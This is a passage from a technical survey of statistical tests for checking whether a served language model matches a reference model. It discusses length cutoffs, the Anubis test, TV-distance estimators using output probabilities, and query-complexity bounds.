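The formula for L needs correcting as well. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* calculates L from a description of the reference as an expression built from smaller parts. If a part repeats and stops with probability α after each repetition, its length is multiplied by log(e/3)/log(1 − α), rounded up. For repeated "ha"s with α = 0.01 and e/3 = 0.05, this gives 299, which is correct. (This version always writes at least one "ha", hence the difference from 298.)

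*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* replaces α with the spectral radius ρ, which describes how the total weight of all strings of a given length changes as the length grows by one. In the "ha" automaton, ρ is 0.99, the probability of continuing. But the formula still takes the logarithm of 1 − ρ, as if ρ were the probability of stopping. It therefore gives log(0.05)/log(0.01), or 0.65, which rounds up to 1, even though about 98% of the automaton's strings are longer than one symbol. For an automaton that continues with probability 0.1, the formula gives 29 when 1 is enough. Replacing 1 − ρ with ρ fixes the one-state case, though automata with several states need an extra constant.

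The 2025 rules have a smaller problem in a step whose proof the paper leaves to the reader. When one part follows another, the rule adds their length limits, but each part can overrun separately. For example, if ten parts in a row each write one symbol 96% of the time and more than one otherwise, the rule at e/3 = 0.05 allows one symbol per part and ten in total. The chance that at least one part overruns, making the whole string longer than ten symbols, is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%.

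An auditor with an explicit automaton can find a sufficient length directly, without either formula. Let M be the sum of the matrices of all the symbols. The total weight of all strings of length k is then the row of starting weights times Mᵏ times the column of stopping weights, a fact that Agarwal and Thakkar use to compute the total over all lengths. The auditor can add up these weights from k = 0 until the remaining probability is small enough. For the three-state automaton above, a maximum length of 11 symbols is enough to leave out less than 5% of the probability. The 2026 formula gives at most 9, but strings longer than 9 symbols still hold 6.7% of the probability.

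### Merging the long strings

The auditor can repair the tester by replacing each output longer than L with the same extra list entry, "long", instead of discarding it, and by doing the same for the reference. Neither paper includes this change, but proving that it works takes only a few lines.

Let x be the probability that the reference writes a string longer than L, and let y be the same probability for the audited model. Before merging, the long strings contribute at most x + y to the l1 distance, which happens when the two models never write the same long string. After merging, they contribute the difference between x and y, which is at least y − x. Merging therefore lowers the distance by at most

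(x + y) − (y − x) = 2x

and it can never raise the distance. A model within e1 of the reference is still within e1 after merging, and a model at e2 or more is still at e2 − 2x or more. So a finite test with thresholds e1 and e2 − 2x, run on the merged list, is a valid test with thresholds e1 and e2 on strings of any length.

The auditor does not need to know anything about y, because it cancels. If the audited model produces too many long strings, the entry "long" occurs too often and the finite test counts the excess as part of the distance, so no separate check is needed. Outputs that never end also fall under "long". *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) describes pathological models that give such outputs a positive probability, but proves that many popular families of language models do not. Merging also saves tokens,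 since the auditor can stop each output one token after L.

In the running example, the thresholds are l1 0.2 and 0.4 (TV 0.1 and 0.2). A cut with x = 0.05 leaves the finite test with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3. At x = 0.1 the gap between the thresholds disappears, so more than 90% of the reference's answers must end within L tokens. The papers use x up to e/3 and a finite test with thresholds of e/3 and e, which gives a valid test that accepts up to e/3 and rejects from 5e/3. To accept at 0.2, that test would need a reject threshold of 1.0 (TV 0.5).

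A longer cut makes x smaller and leaves a wider interval, but it lengthens the list. For the "ha" automaton, x = 0.01 requires L = 458, while x = 0.09 requires only L = 239. With a large vocabulary, the length of the list matters far more than the width of the interval. Narrowing the interval from 0.18 to 0.02 multiplies the number of outputs by about 80, if that number grows with the inverse square of the width. Allowing one more token multiplies the length of the list by 151,643. The auditor should therefore choose a short cut and accept a narrow interval.

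### What the list costs

Even when strings are cut off at a short length, the list of possible strings is very long. The table uses Qwen's vocabulary and the finite-test formulas without constants, and it assumes that x is close to 0.

| Longest string kept | Strings on the list | Exact equality, reject at l1 0.4 (TV 0.2) | Accept at l1 0.2 (TV 0.1), reject at 0.4 (TV 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 152,000 | 2,400 | 20,000 to 240,000 |
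| 2 tokens | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 950,000 | 1.5 billion to 36 billion |
| 20 tokens | 4 × 10¹⁰³ | 4 × 10⁵² | 10¹⁰¹ to 10¹⁰⁴ |

Merging makes the test valid for strings of any length, but the test needs too many samples to be practical for answers longer than about one token. Price and colleagues note that even with two possible tokens, testing exact equality on strings of length n takes order 2^(n/2) samples. They give this as a reason for studying interfaces that return more than complete outputs.

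The auditor can do better by merging strings according to their probability instead of their length. The proof above uses only the total probability that the reference gives to the merged strings, so it holds for any set of strings chosen using the reference alone. For example, the auditor can keep every string whose reference probability is at least t and merge the rest. At most 1/t strings can have that much probability, so t = 10⁻⁶ keeps at most a million. The auditor never has to write out the list, because a local copy of the reference gives the probability of each output, which determines whether to keep or merge it. The auditor can estimate x by sampling from the reference.

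Canonne and colleagues likewise treat the rarest outputs as one group in their test for a specific reference, with a total reference probability of at most e2/20. Their theorem for that setting already covers infinite lists, which counts against the claim in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* that its framework is the first to do so.

Whether merging by probability helps depends on how predictable the reference is. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. They interpret it as the effective number of plausible next tokens. They sampled from Llama models at temperature 1, restricted at each step to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Training a model to follow instructions cut its branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and up to tenfold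 at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor also tended to fall as the answer went on.

With a constant branching factor of 1.2, the effective number of 20-token strings is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, compared with 4 × 10¹⁰³ possible strings. The list has to be longer than 38 because it must also cover fairly unlikely strings. For example, a model that chooses between two tokens at every step with probabilities 0.96 and 0.04 has a branching factor of about 1.18. Its effective number of 20-token strings is 29, but the auditor needs about 200 strings to cover 95% of the probability, which is still few enough to test easily.

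The effective number still grows exponentially with length. At a branching factor of 1.2, it is about 80 million for 100 tokens, and the formulas give 7 million to 130 million outputs for the running example. For 250 tokens, it is about 6 × 10¹⁹. Almost every answer of that length is too rare to be on any list the auditor could use. Nearly all of the reference's probability therefore falls into the merged entry, and x is close to 1, far above the limit of 0.1.

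## Tests that read output probabilities

When almost every output is too rare to occur twice, an auditor can learn little about its probability from counts. An auditor who can read the probability directly does not need counts. If only the reference's probabilities are available, the auditor can detect many substitutes but still needs about as many samples as before to accept a good model. If both models' probabilities are available, a few hundred outputs of any length are enough to accept or reject.

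### Sorting outputs by reference probability

Canonne, Pote and Sarkar built a test called Anubis for an auditor who holds a batch of outputs of uncertain origin and can compute the reference's probability of each. The auditor draws a second batch of the same size from the reference, and Anubis compares the two:

1. It sorts all outputs into buckets by their reference probability. One bucket holds outputs with a probability between 1/2 and 1, the next those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on, with a leftover bucket for everything below a chosen floor.
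2. It compares the share of each batch that falls into each bucket, and rejects if the cumulative shares differ too much at any point.
3. Inside each bucket it compares repeated outputs, using a simplified form of the chi-square-type statistic, and rejects if any bucket's total is too high.

The second step detects a substitute whose texts are unusually likely or unlikely under the reference. It resembles the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test applied to the logarithm of the reference probability. If two batches of 2,000 outputs come from the same model, the largest gap between their cumulative shares exceeds 0.043 at most about 5% of the time. For batches of 500, the threshold is 0.086. Because the bucket is a score fixed in advance, the part of the gap that exceeds sampling error is also a lower bound on the total variation distance.

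The third step is needed because two models can put the same share of outputs in each bucket and still produce different outputs. Reference probabilities within a bucket differ by at most a factor of two, so the reference is nearly uniform there and repeated outputs are informative. Outputs that occur only once add nothing to the statistic, so if no output repeats, as is usual for long outputs, the test can use only the bucket shares. These can show that a model is far from the reference but not that it is close.

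For example, with 1,000 draws, Anubis would accept the host that serves only a billion of a uniform reference's 10¹² outputs, because its outputs all fall into the same bucket and almost never repeat.

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) presents a simpler method that uses one number, the log-perplexity of a single passage, to decide whether a given model wrote it. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(probability) over the passage's tokens. If the model wrote the passage, this average is close to the value expected under the model's own next-token distributions, and the chance of a large deviation falls exponentially with the passage's length. To limit false attributions, Radvand et al. must assume that the average for text from any other source differs from the expected value by at least some minimum margin.

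A large TV distance does not guarantee such a margin. Suppose the reference chooses between two tokens with equal probability at every step, and a substitute always writes the first of them. Every string then has a log-perplexity of ln 2, which is also the predicted value, so the method attributes the substitute's text to the reference. Over 20 tokens the TV distance is above 0.999999. Anubis would detect this substitute because every sample would be the same string.

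### What the theorem behind Anubis covers

The theorem for Anubis adapts the tolerant test of Canonne, Jain and colleagues. Its sample count matches that test's up to log factors, so it still grows with the number n of possible outputs. Reading the reference's probabilities cannot prevent this growth, because an identity test already assumes that the auditor knows the reference in full.

Canonne, Pote and Sarkar motivate their approach with earlier results in which looking up probabilities removes the dependence on n. But the algorithms in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* look up probabilities in the unknown distribution. Here, the unknown distribution is the audited model's output distribution, and Anubis never reads its probabilities.

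The theorem has two further conditions, which language models rarely meet. One is that the reference must be nearly uniform, meaning that two draws from it match with probability at most 2/n. With a million possible outputs, this excludes any reference that gives a single output a probability above 0.0014. Many prompts have an answer far more likely than that.

The accept threshold must also shrink as the number of buckets grows. For a million outputs and a reject threshold of l1 0.4 (TV 0.2), there are at least 22 buckets, and the proof works only if the accept threshold is below about l1 0.009 (TV 0.0045), even with the most generous constants. For 100-token outputs and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 1,500 buckets and the limit is about l1 0.00013. The running example has an accept threshold of l1 0.2, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

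The practical version of Anubis departs from the theorem. Nobody can count a language model's possible outputs exactly, so Anubis draws samples to decide how many buckets to keep, and lets at most 5% of the samples fall into the leftover bucket.

### One text, several token sequences

The reference probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that decode to it, and there are usually many. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer can decode the text "a!=b" from three tokens, with "!=" as a single token, or from four, with "!" and "=" as separate tokens.

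Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, explain where the extra sequences come from. The tokenizer turns a text into one token sequence, called canonical, by merging characters into larger pieces according to a fixed list of rules. Training uses only canonical sequences. But the softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step, so a model can also produce the same text as other token sequences, and even "Hello, world" has hundreds of these.

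*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the full sum is #P-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every model and text. Anubis approximates the sum with EVAL+, which cuts the canonical sequence into pieces of at most d tokens, looks for other sequences of d tokens that decode to the same piece of text, and adds up their probabilities. The search tries every combination of d tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and d = 2, that is 2.5 billion pairs, so Canonne, Pote and Sarkar did not go beyond d = 2 in their experiments.

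As printed, EVAL+ sums over several places to make each cut, so it counts some sequences more than once. At d = 2 it counts the canonical sequence of a four-token text twice, and that of a 20-token text 4,181 times. The result is therefore not the lower bound on the probability that the paper describes. This error would invalidate a method that needs the probability itself, but it matters less for Anubis because the auditor applies the same procedure to both batches. Any error puts a given text in the same wrong bucket in both, so it cannot create a difference between two batches from the same model.

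Many auditors use only the canonical sequence. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found that ignoring the others changes the log-likelihood of a text by no more than 0.5% in most cases, and by more when the text has long, complex words. But if a text has probability e⁻²⁰⁰, a 0.5% change in the log-likelihood changes the probability by a factor of 2.7, enough to move the text by one or two buckets.

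The error can be larger for text that a model has written itself. Vieira and colleagues' figures imply that when Llama 3.1 8B generates whole strings from its full vocabulary, only about 40% of them are canonical. So, averaged over the texts the model writes, the canonical sequence carries about 40% of a text's probability. Top-k truncation should raise this share, since the tokens that lead to other sequences mostly have very low probabilities.

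An auditor who receives the tokens themselves can avoid the problem by comparing distributions over token sequences. Decoding tokens into text cannot increase the TV distance, so two models that are close over token sequences are also close over texts. The reverse does not hold, because two hosts with the same distribution over texts are at TV distance 1 over token sequences if they always split the texts into tokens differently.

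### How well Anubis separates mixtures

Canonne, Pote and Sarkar tested Anubis on code. For each of the 164 Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark, they drew 2,000 solutions from each of three small models: Stable Code, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma. They used DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma in turn as the reference. They built each test batch by replacing a random share of Stable Code's solutions with solutions from the reference. Anubis then had to determine whether the percentage of reference solutions in a batch was at least an upper threshold or at most a lower one.

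They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen batch of the first kind a better score than one of the second kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Anubis scored above 0.9 for both references when the upper percentage was 90 or 100 and the lower percentage was 10, 20 or 30.

It also beat detectGPT, a detector of machine-written text, in every setting, but detectGPT is a fairly weak baseline for this task. It checks whether a text is more probable than slightly altered versions of it, assuming that a model's own text sits at a local peak of its distribution. Working code tends to sit at such a peak whichever model wrote it, because most small changes break it, so Canonne, Pote and Sarkar expected detectGPT to do badly. DetectGPT is also designed for single texts, so they had to aggregate its scores over each batch.

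By the mixture identity, the TV distance between a batch's source and the reference is the share of Stable Code solutions times the TV distance between the two models on that problem. The distance between the models is near 1 for long programs and smaller where both often write the same short solution.

| Share from the reference | TV if the two models never write the same solution | TV if the two models are at TV 0.5 |
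|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The hardest setting with a reported AUROC above 0.9 is 90% against 30%. If the models' solutions don't overlap, this corresponds to accepting at TV 0.1 and rejecting at TV 0.7 (l1 0.2 and 1.4). The running example also accepts at TV 0.1 but rejects at TV 0.2, which corresponds to 90% against 80%. Its undecided interval is a sixth as wide, and the experiment reports no result for that setting.

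An AUROC of 0.9 can also leave a high error rate. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a cutoff that makes the two error rates equal misclassifies about 18% of each group. Reducing both error rates to 5% would require an AUROC of 0.99. The cutoff must still be found separately, because the AUROC doesn't provide it.

Canonne, Pote and Sarkar varied the batch from 500 to 2,000 solutions, with the lower percentage fixed at 0. Larger batches gave better results, and they report at least 80% reliability with 1,000 solutions, though they note that their theory seems to require far more samples. This is probably because a lower percentage of 0 means the auditor has to reject pure Stable Code, and rejecting a different model takes few outputs when the auditor has a good score. The reference probability appears to be a good score. The experiment is therefore good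 evidence that Anubis detects substitution, but little evidence that it can certify closeness.

### Turning two probabilities into a distance

The position is much better when the auditor can read both models' probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability of output x under the model that supplies the outputs, and q(x) its probability under the other model. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the total amount by which p exceeds q on some outputs equals the total by which it falls short on the rest. Each total is half the l1 distance, which is the TV distance:

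TV(p, q) = Σ max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = Σ p(x) · max(0, 1 − q(x)/p(x))

The last sum is an average over outputs drawn from p, so the auditor can estimate it by drawing outputs from p, computing max(0, 1 − q(x)/p(x)) for each, and taking the mean. Division by zero cannot occur, because an output with p(x) = 0 is never drawn. An output that is impossible under q contributes 1, whereas it would make the KL divergence infinite. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* introduced this estimator, and Price and colleagues adapted it to language models.

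Endpoint A from the running example, which here supplies the outputs, shows how it works.

| Output | Endpoint A, p | Reference, q | max(0, 1 − q/p) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.143 | 0.05 |
| red | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to 0.1, the TV distance between the two.

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. To be within e of the true TV distance, except with probability d, the auditor needs

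N = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

outputs. For e = 0.05 and d = 0.05 this is 737.8, so 738 outputs are enough. The formula does not contain the number of possible outputs, and 738 is as valid for 250-token completions as for three colours. The auditor then accepts if the estimate is at most 0.15 (l1 0.3) and rejects otherwise. With 95% confidence, a model at TV 0.1 or less passes and a model above TV 0.2 fails.

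The 738 outputs give an estimate with a margin of error on both sides. A verdict needs just the 600 outputs given earlier, because only an error towards the wrong side of the cut matters. A sharper inequality lowers the number to about 300, with the cut moved slightly, to 0.145. It uses the fact that averages near 0 vary less than averages near one half.

The real error depends on how the difference is spread over the outputs. Suppose a host diverts one request in ten to a model whose texts the reference never produces. Every diverted output contributes 1 and every genuine one contributes 0, so the estimate is the fraction of outputs that were diverted. The standard deviation is 0.3, the largest possible at TV 0.1. For endpoint A, where all the probabilities have shifted a little, it is about 0.08. With 738 outputs, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.022 for the diverting host and 0.006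 for endpoint A. An auditor can estimate the standard deviation from the sample and report the narrower margin.

Testing exact equality takes even fewer observations, because the auditor only has to find one output that is more probable under the audited model than under the reference. If the TV distance is 0.2, at least 20% of the audited model's outputs qualify, so 14 sampled outputs have a more than 95% chance of including one. In general, *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* shows that, with thresholds in TV, an exact test takes order 1/e2 observations and a tolerant test order 1/(e2 − e1)², and that neither can be improved by more than a constant factor. A tolerant test therefore still needs more observations, but the number no longer depends on the length of the list.

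### Whose outputs to draw, and whose word to take

The formula gives the same distance whichever model supplies the outputs, but the auditor should draw them from the audited model because the interface then only has to return the probabilities of the tokens it generates. The auditor computes the reference's probabilities on a local copy. If the outputs came from the reference, the interface would have to score texts that the auditor supplied.

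Many interfaces return such probabilities. Radvand and colleagues report that OpenAI's Chat Completions interface and Cohere's Chat interface do, as does Google's Gemini interface for some models, but Anthropic's Claude interface does not. The values must describe the distribution that the host samples from, after temperature and truncation. They must also be exact, but noise in real serving systems prevents this.

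A more basic difficulty is that the provider supplies the probabilities. A dishonest provider can serve a substitute model and report, for each text it returns, the probability that the genuine model would have given it. Every ratio q(x)/p(x) is then 1, and the estimated distance is 0. To detect this, the auditor must check whether the outputs follow the reported probabilities. Since those are the reference's probabilities, this is the original identity test, in which the auditor can read only the reference's probabilities. Comparing bucket shares would probably catch a crude substitute, but the auditor would need the full sample count to prove that the provider is honest.

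The estimator is therefore best suited to auditors who control both systems or have reason to trust the reported values. Price and colleagues mention a provider that wants to know how far a more efficient serving setup has moved from its old one, and such a provider has no motive to falsify the values it reports to itself.

### The cost in queries

Longer outputs don't increase the number of sequences the auditor needs, but each sequence takes more queries. From here on, n is the length of an output in tokens, not the number of possible outputs. At one prefix query per token, the auditor needs n queries to each model per output. In practice, the auditor adds the logarithms of the next-token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, because the product is often too small for a computer to store.

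Estimating TV distance to within an additive error of e takes on the order of 1/e² outputs, or n/e² queries if each output has n tokens. For an error of 0.05 and 250-token completions, the auditor needs 738 outputs and therefore 738 × 250 = 184,500 next-token distributions from each model, provided the auditor saves the audited model's probabilities while it generates.

Price and colleagues prove that no method can improve on order n/e² by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it chooses each query based on all previous answers. They construct two models that generate strings of n bits. The first few bits select one of many branches at random. Within a branch, both models follow the same hidden path and can differ only at the last bit. In some branches, the last bit is a fair coin flip under both models. In the others, one model always outputs 0 and the other always outputs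 1. The TV distance between the models equals the share of branches where they differ.

The auditor can't tell whether the models differ in a branch until it queries the prefix at the end of that branch's hidden path. The path is almost n bits long, and each answer along the way provides at most a constant amount of information about it, so checking one branch takes on the order of n queries. Checking one branch gives the auditor as much information as a single flip of a biased coin, and estimating a coin's bias to within e takes on the order of 1/e² flips. The auditor therefore needs on the order of n/e² queries in total.

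Price and colleagues built a pair of this type with 128-bit strings, in which 12 bits choose among 4,096 branches, and calculated its TV distance exactly as 0.388. With exact probabilities, the estimator's average error shrank in proportion to N^(−0.493) as the number of outputs N grew, close to the theoretical rate of N^(−0.5).

The lower bound counts queries to both models, but for an auditor with a local copy of the reference, only queries to the provider matter. Such an auditor could trace the hidden paths on the local copy, then send the provider one query at the end of each path. If only queries to the provider are counted, this construction does not rule out any number of queries below order 1/e².

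## Sampling next tokens and averaging noisy probabilities

An auditor can estimate the probability of an output even if the interface returns no probabilities, as long as it accepts prefix queries. The probability of an output is the product of its next-token probabilities. To estimate each of these, the auditor can send the preceding tokens as a prefix many times and count how often the output's next token comes back.

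Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 20 steps, so any particular output has a probability of about one in a million. To estimate that probability from whole outputs with a typical error of 14%, the auditor must see the output about 50 times, which takes about 50 million outputs. With prefix queries, the auditor can make 1,000 queries at each position, or 20,000 in total. The estimate of each token's conditional probability then has a typical error of 3%, and the product of the estimates has a typical error of 14%. For an output of 100 tokens, the same accuracy takes about 6 × 10³¹ whole outputs or 500,000 prefix queries.

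The number of queries the second method needs grows with the square of the string's length, n. The errors of the n factors partly cancel, so the error of the product is about √n times the error of one factor. To keep the product's error fixed, the auditor must raise the number of queries at each of the n positions in proportion to n. Adar (2025), in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, proves that this growth is unavoidable for strings of bits, where estimating a string's probability to within a factor of 1 ± e takes order n²/e² prefix queries. In the hard case, each next-bit probability along the string is above or below one half by an amount of order e/√n. The string's probability depends on how many are above, and the auditor can find this out only by sampling the next bit many times at each of the n positions.

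### From n³ to n²

An auditor can estimate a TV distance to within e by scoring about 1/e² outputs in this way under both models. *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning* (Kumar, Meel and Pote, 2023) introduced the first tolerant test of this kind for two unknown models. At each position, the test repeats the query until the output's token has come up a fixed number of times, then divides that number by the number of queries.

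The method is slow for rare tokens. They matter little when the test scores an output under the model that wrote it, because that model seldom writes them. But the test also scores each output under the other model, where one of its tokens might have a probability of one in a billion. Kumar and colleagues therefore "tame" that model by occasionally replacing its token with one drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. They can do this with a probability of only about e/n at each position if the total change in TV over n positions is to stay below order e. With a vocabulary of m tokens, each token then has a probability of at least about e/(nm), and the whole test takes order n³m/e⁵ queries. The constants are also large. For 128-bit strings and the thresholds of the running example (TV 0.1 and 0.2), the test caps its queries at about 2 × 10²¹.

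An auditor who knows one of the models can avoid most of this. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives a method called CubeProbe that queries only the unknown model. It takes on the order of n²/e⁴ queries for strings of n bits, and Price and colleagues give n²m/e⁴ for a vocabulary of m tokens.

Adar tests two unknown models with n²/e⁴ queries, but only for a two-symbol vocabulary. The method uses the chain rule for KL divergence. The frequencies observed in r queries at a prefix have an expected KL of at most 1/r from the true next-bit distribution, so the expected total over n positions is at most n/r. Setting r = n/e² makes this bound e², and by Pinsker's inequality the observed frequencies then define a complete distribution within TV of order e of the model's own. The auditor measures these frequencies only at prefixes that come up, and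 stores them for reuse. Encoding each token as a series of bits does not extend the result to larger vocabularies, as Kumar and colleagues point out for tests on bits in general, because a prefix query can fix whole tokens but not the first few bits of one.

The current best bound replaces m with K, the largest number of tokens that can follow any prefix. Under top-20 sampling, K is slightly more than 20 because rounding noise changes which tokens are in the top 20. Price and colleagues repeated queries up to 64 times on five Qwen models and found that the number of different tokens appearing in the top 20 across repeats exceeded 20 by 3 to 5% on the dense models and by about 10% on a mixture-of-experts model.

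The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last column uses outputs of 250 tokens, Qwen's vocabulary of 151,643, K = 20 and a TV error of 0.05, which is what the running example needs.

| Access and source | Order of queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens, both models unknown (Kumar and colleagues) | n³m/e⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Sampled tokens, one model known (Bhattacharyya and colleagues) | n²m/e⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
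| Sampled tokens, two symbols only (Adar) | n²/e⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
| Sampled tokens, both models unknown (Price and colleagues) | n²K/e² | 500 million |
| Lower bound for sampled tokens (Price and colleagues) | nK/e² | 2 million |
| Exact probabilities (Price and colleagues) | n/e² | 100,000 |

Half a billion queries is still far too many for most auditors, especially since each query resends the prompt plus a prefix averaging about 125 tokens.

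### A formula that copes with rare tokens

When the auditor has to estimate the probabilities, Price and colleagues replace the one-sided formula max(0, 1 − q/p) with a symmetric one. If each output x comes from either model with equal probability, then TV(p, q) is the average of

|p(x) − q(x)| / (p(x) + q(x))

For endpoint A and the reference, the calculation is:

| Output | Endpoint A, p | Reference, q | Chance of drawing it | \|p − q\|/(p + q) | Contribution |
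|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.111 | 0.050 |
| green | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.077 | 0.025 |
| red | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.111 | 0.025 |

The contributions again add up to 0.1. When the auditor has to estimate p and q, the basic procedure has four steps:

1. Flip a fair coin to choose a model, and draw an output from it.
2. At each position of the output, query both models r times with the preceding text and average the answers. If the answers are sampled tokens, the average is the share that match the output's own next token.
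3. Multiply the averages along the output to get estimates of p and q, and put them into the formula.
4. Repeat for many outputs and take the mean.

This procedure needs no taming, because an error in p or q matters only relative to p + q. If a token is so rare under one model that it never appears in r queries, the estimated probability of the output under that model is 0 and the formula gives 1. This is nearly right if the output is much more probable under the other model.

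### Why noise inflates the distance

The formula contains an absolute value, so errors in the estimates of p and q do not average out. If two models are identical, the true value is 0 for every output, but the estimates still differ by chance, and the absolute value makes any difference positive.

Two copies of the model that chooses between two equally likely tokens have a true TV of 0. With outputs of 100 tokens and 1,000 queries to each copy at each position, the procedure reports a TV of about 0.17 (l1 0.34). The auditor in the running example, where the cut is at TV 0.15, would therefore reject a perfect copy. Scoring more outputs would make the auditor more certain of this estimate without correcting it. More queries per position reduce the error. The estimate falls to about 0.09 with 4,000 queries and to 0.05 with about 12,700.

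Sampling tokens can also make the procedure underestimate the distance. If a token never appears in the repeats from either model, both of its estimated probabilities are 0, so the procedure records no difference for that token. When Price and colleagues tried the basic procedure with sampled tokens on two real serving engines, they measured little more than a quarter of the distance they found using probabilities.

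### The noise parameter

The number of repeats needed depends on how noisy a single answer is. Price and colleagues measure the noise at each prefix by dividing each token's returned probability by its true probability and taking the variance of that ratio over repeated queries. They then average these variances over tokens, weighting each by the token's true probability. σ² is an upper bound on this average at every prefix. If an interface returns probabilities with a typical error of 1%, σ is 0.01 and σ² is 0.0001. For a single sampled token, σ² is the number of possible next tokens minus one, or 2 with three colours to choose from.

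The noise model also covers independent Gaussian errors in the logits. If these errors have variance γ², then σ² is at most 2γ²/(1 − 2γ²), provided γ² is below one half. For example, if γ is 0.1, σ is at most about 0.14.

Price and colleagues assume that the returned probabilities are correct on average, which they regard as true by definition. A server draws each token from the noisy probabilities it has just computed, so over many requests the tokens follow the average of those probabilities, and that average is the distribution under test. It is a stronger assumption that repeated queries are independent, since each query can change the server's state for the next.

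An auditor can measure σ² without knowing the true probabilities. Price and colleagues sent each prefix many times, split the answers into two halves, and compared the average of the first r answers in one half with the average of the entire other half. If the noise model is right, the squared relative difference shrinks predictably as r grows, and every r should give the same estimate of σ². On a small Qwen model, with 248 repeats at 50,000 positions, eight values of r from 1 to 124 gave estimates that agreed to within 15%. The noisiest 1% of positions had at least 12 times the average σ², and the noisiest position had about 100 times the average. An auditor who used the median instead of the mean would underestimate σ² roughly fourfold.

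Averaging r answers at each position divides the relative variance σ² by r. Over n positions, the variances add up to about nσ²/r, and the bias in the estimated distance is at most on the order of √(nσ²/r). To keep the bias below e, the auditor needs r on the order of nσ²/e². With n positions per output and 1/e² outputs, the basic procedure takes on the order of n²σ²/e⁴ queries.

### Many rough estimates and a few fine ones

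The basic procedure is wasteful because it scores every output with the full number of repeats. The auditor needs many outputs because they differ a lot from one another, but the correction for noise is similar enough across outputs to estimate from a few. Price and colleagues therefore use multilevel Monte Carlo, a standard statistical technique.

At the lowest level, the auditor scores many outputs with few repeats, which gives a precise but inflated estimate. At the next level, the auditor scores fewer outputs, each one twice, once with the same few repeats and once with double that number. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much doubling the repeats reduces the inflation. Each further level doubles the repeats again. The first estimate plus all the average differences approximates the value that the level with the most repeats would have produced.

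The two scores in each pair must be for the same output, so that both are close to that output's true value and their difference varies little. If they were for different outputs, the variation between outputs would obscure the correction. Doubling the number of repeats roughly halves the variance of the difference, so half as many outputs are enough and every level takes about the same amount of computation.

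For the model with two equally likely tokens (σ² = 1), outputs of 100 tokens and a TV error of 0.05, the scheme looks like this if all its unspecified constants are 1:

| Level | Queries per position | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 200 and 100 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 3,200 and 1,600 | 125 |
| 9 | 51,200 and 25,600 | 8 |

All ten levels together take about 580 million queries to each model, while scoring 400 outputs at the finest level would take 2 billion. The reduction grows as the allowed error shrinks. At a TV error of 0.01, the same calculation gives about a fiftyfold reduction in queries.

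In general, the scheme takes order

(n + n²σ²)/e²

queries, times log²(1/e). With exact probabilities, σ² is 0 and the bound is n/e², the same as for the simpler estimator apart from the logarithms. With sampled tokens, σ² is just below K and the bound becomes n²K/e². In between, noise adds little as long as σ² is below 1/n. For outputs of 250 tokens, that means a σ below about 0.06, and the highest value that Price and colleagues report for the two engines they compared is 0.019.

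If the auditor has exact probabilities for one model, such as a local copy of the reference, only the other model needs repeated queries.

The best number of levels depends on how noisy the scores are. Price and colleagues added artificial noise to their synthetic pair of models over 128-bit strings and compared schedules of one to four levels. At σ = 0.04, four levels matched the accuracy of a single level with 256 repeats using about a seventh of the computation. As they raised σ to 0.5 and 0.8, the best schedule had fewer levels, because the roughest scores were too noisy to help predict the finer ones. An auditor can use a small pilot sample to check whether the difference between two levels varies as much as the finer score itself. If it does, the rougher level adds computation without any benefit.

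### Exact probabilities against sampled tokens

On the same synthetic pair, whose true TV is 0.388 (l1 0.776), the estimator needed about 600 times as many queries to reach a root-mean-square error of 0.05 in TV when the interface returned only sampled tokens as when it returned exact probabilities. With noisy probabilities (σ between 0.04 and 0.5), the number of queries needed was between these two. The theoretical bounds for sampled tokens and exact probabilities differ by a factor of nK, which is 256 here, so theory and experiment agree on the order of magnitude.

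The gap widens as the auditor asks for more accuracy. In the experiment, halving the error took about four times as many queries with exact probabilities, but almost nine times as many with sampled tokens. With N queries, the error for sampled tokens fell in proportion to N^(−0.32), which is slower than the theorem's rate of N^(−0.5), ignoring logarithmic factors.

### The missing factor of n

For sampled tokens, the best known method takes on the order of n²K/e² queries, and the best lower bound is on the order of nK/e², both up to logarithmic factors. These differ by a factor of n, so testing 250-token outputs could require up to 250 times fewer queries than the best known method uses.

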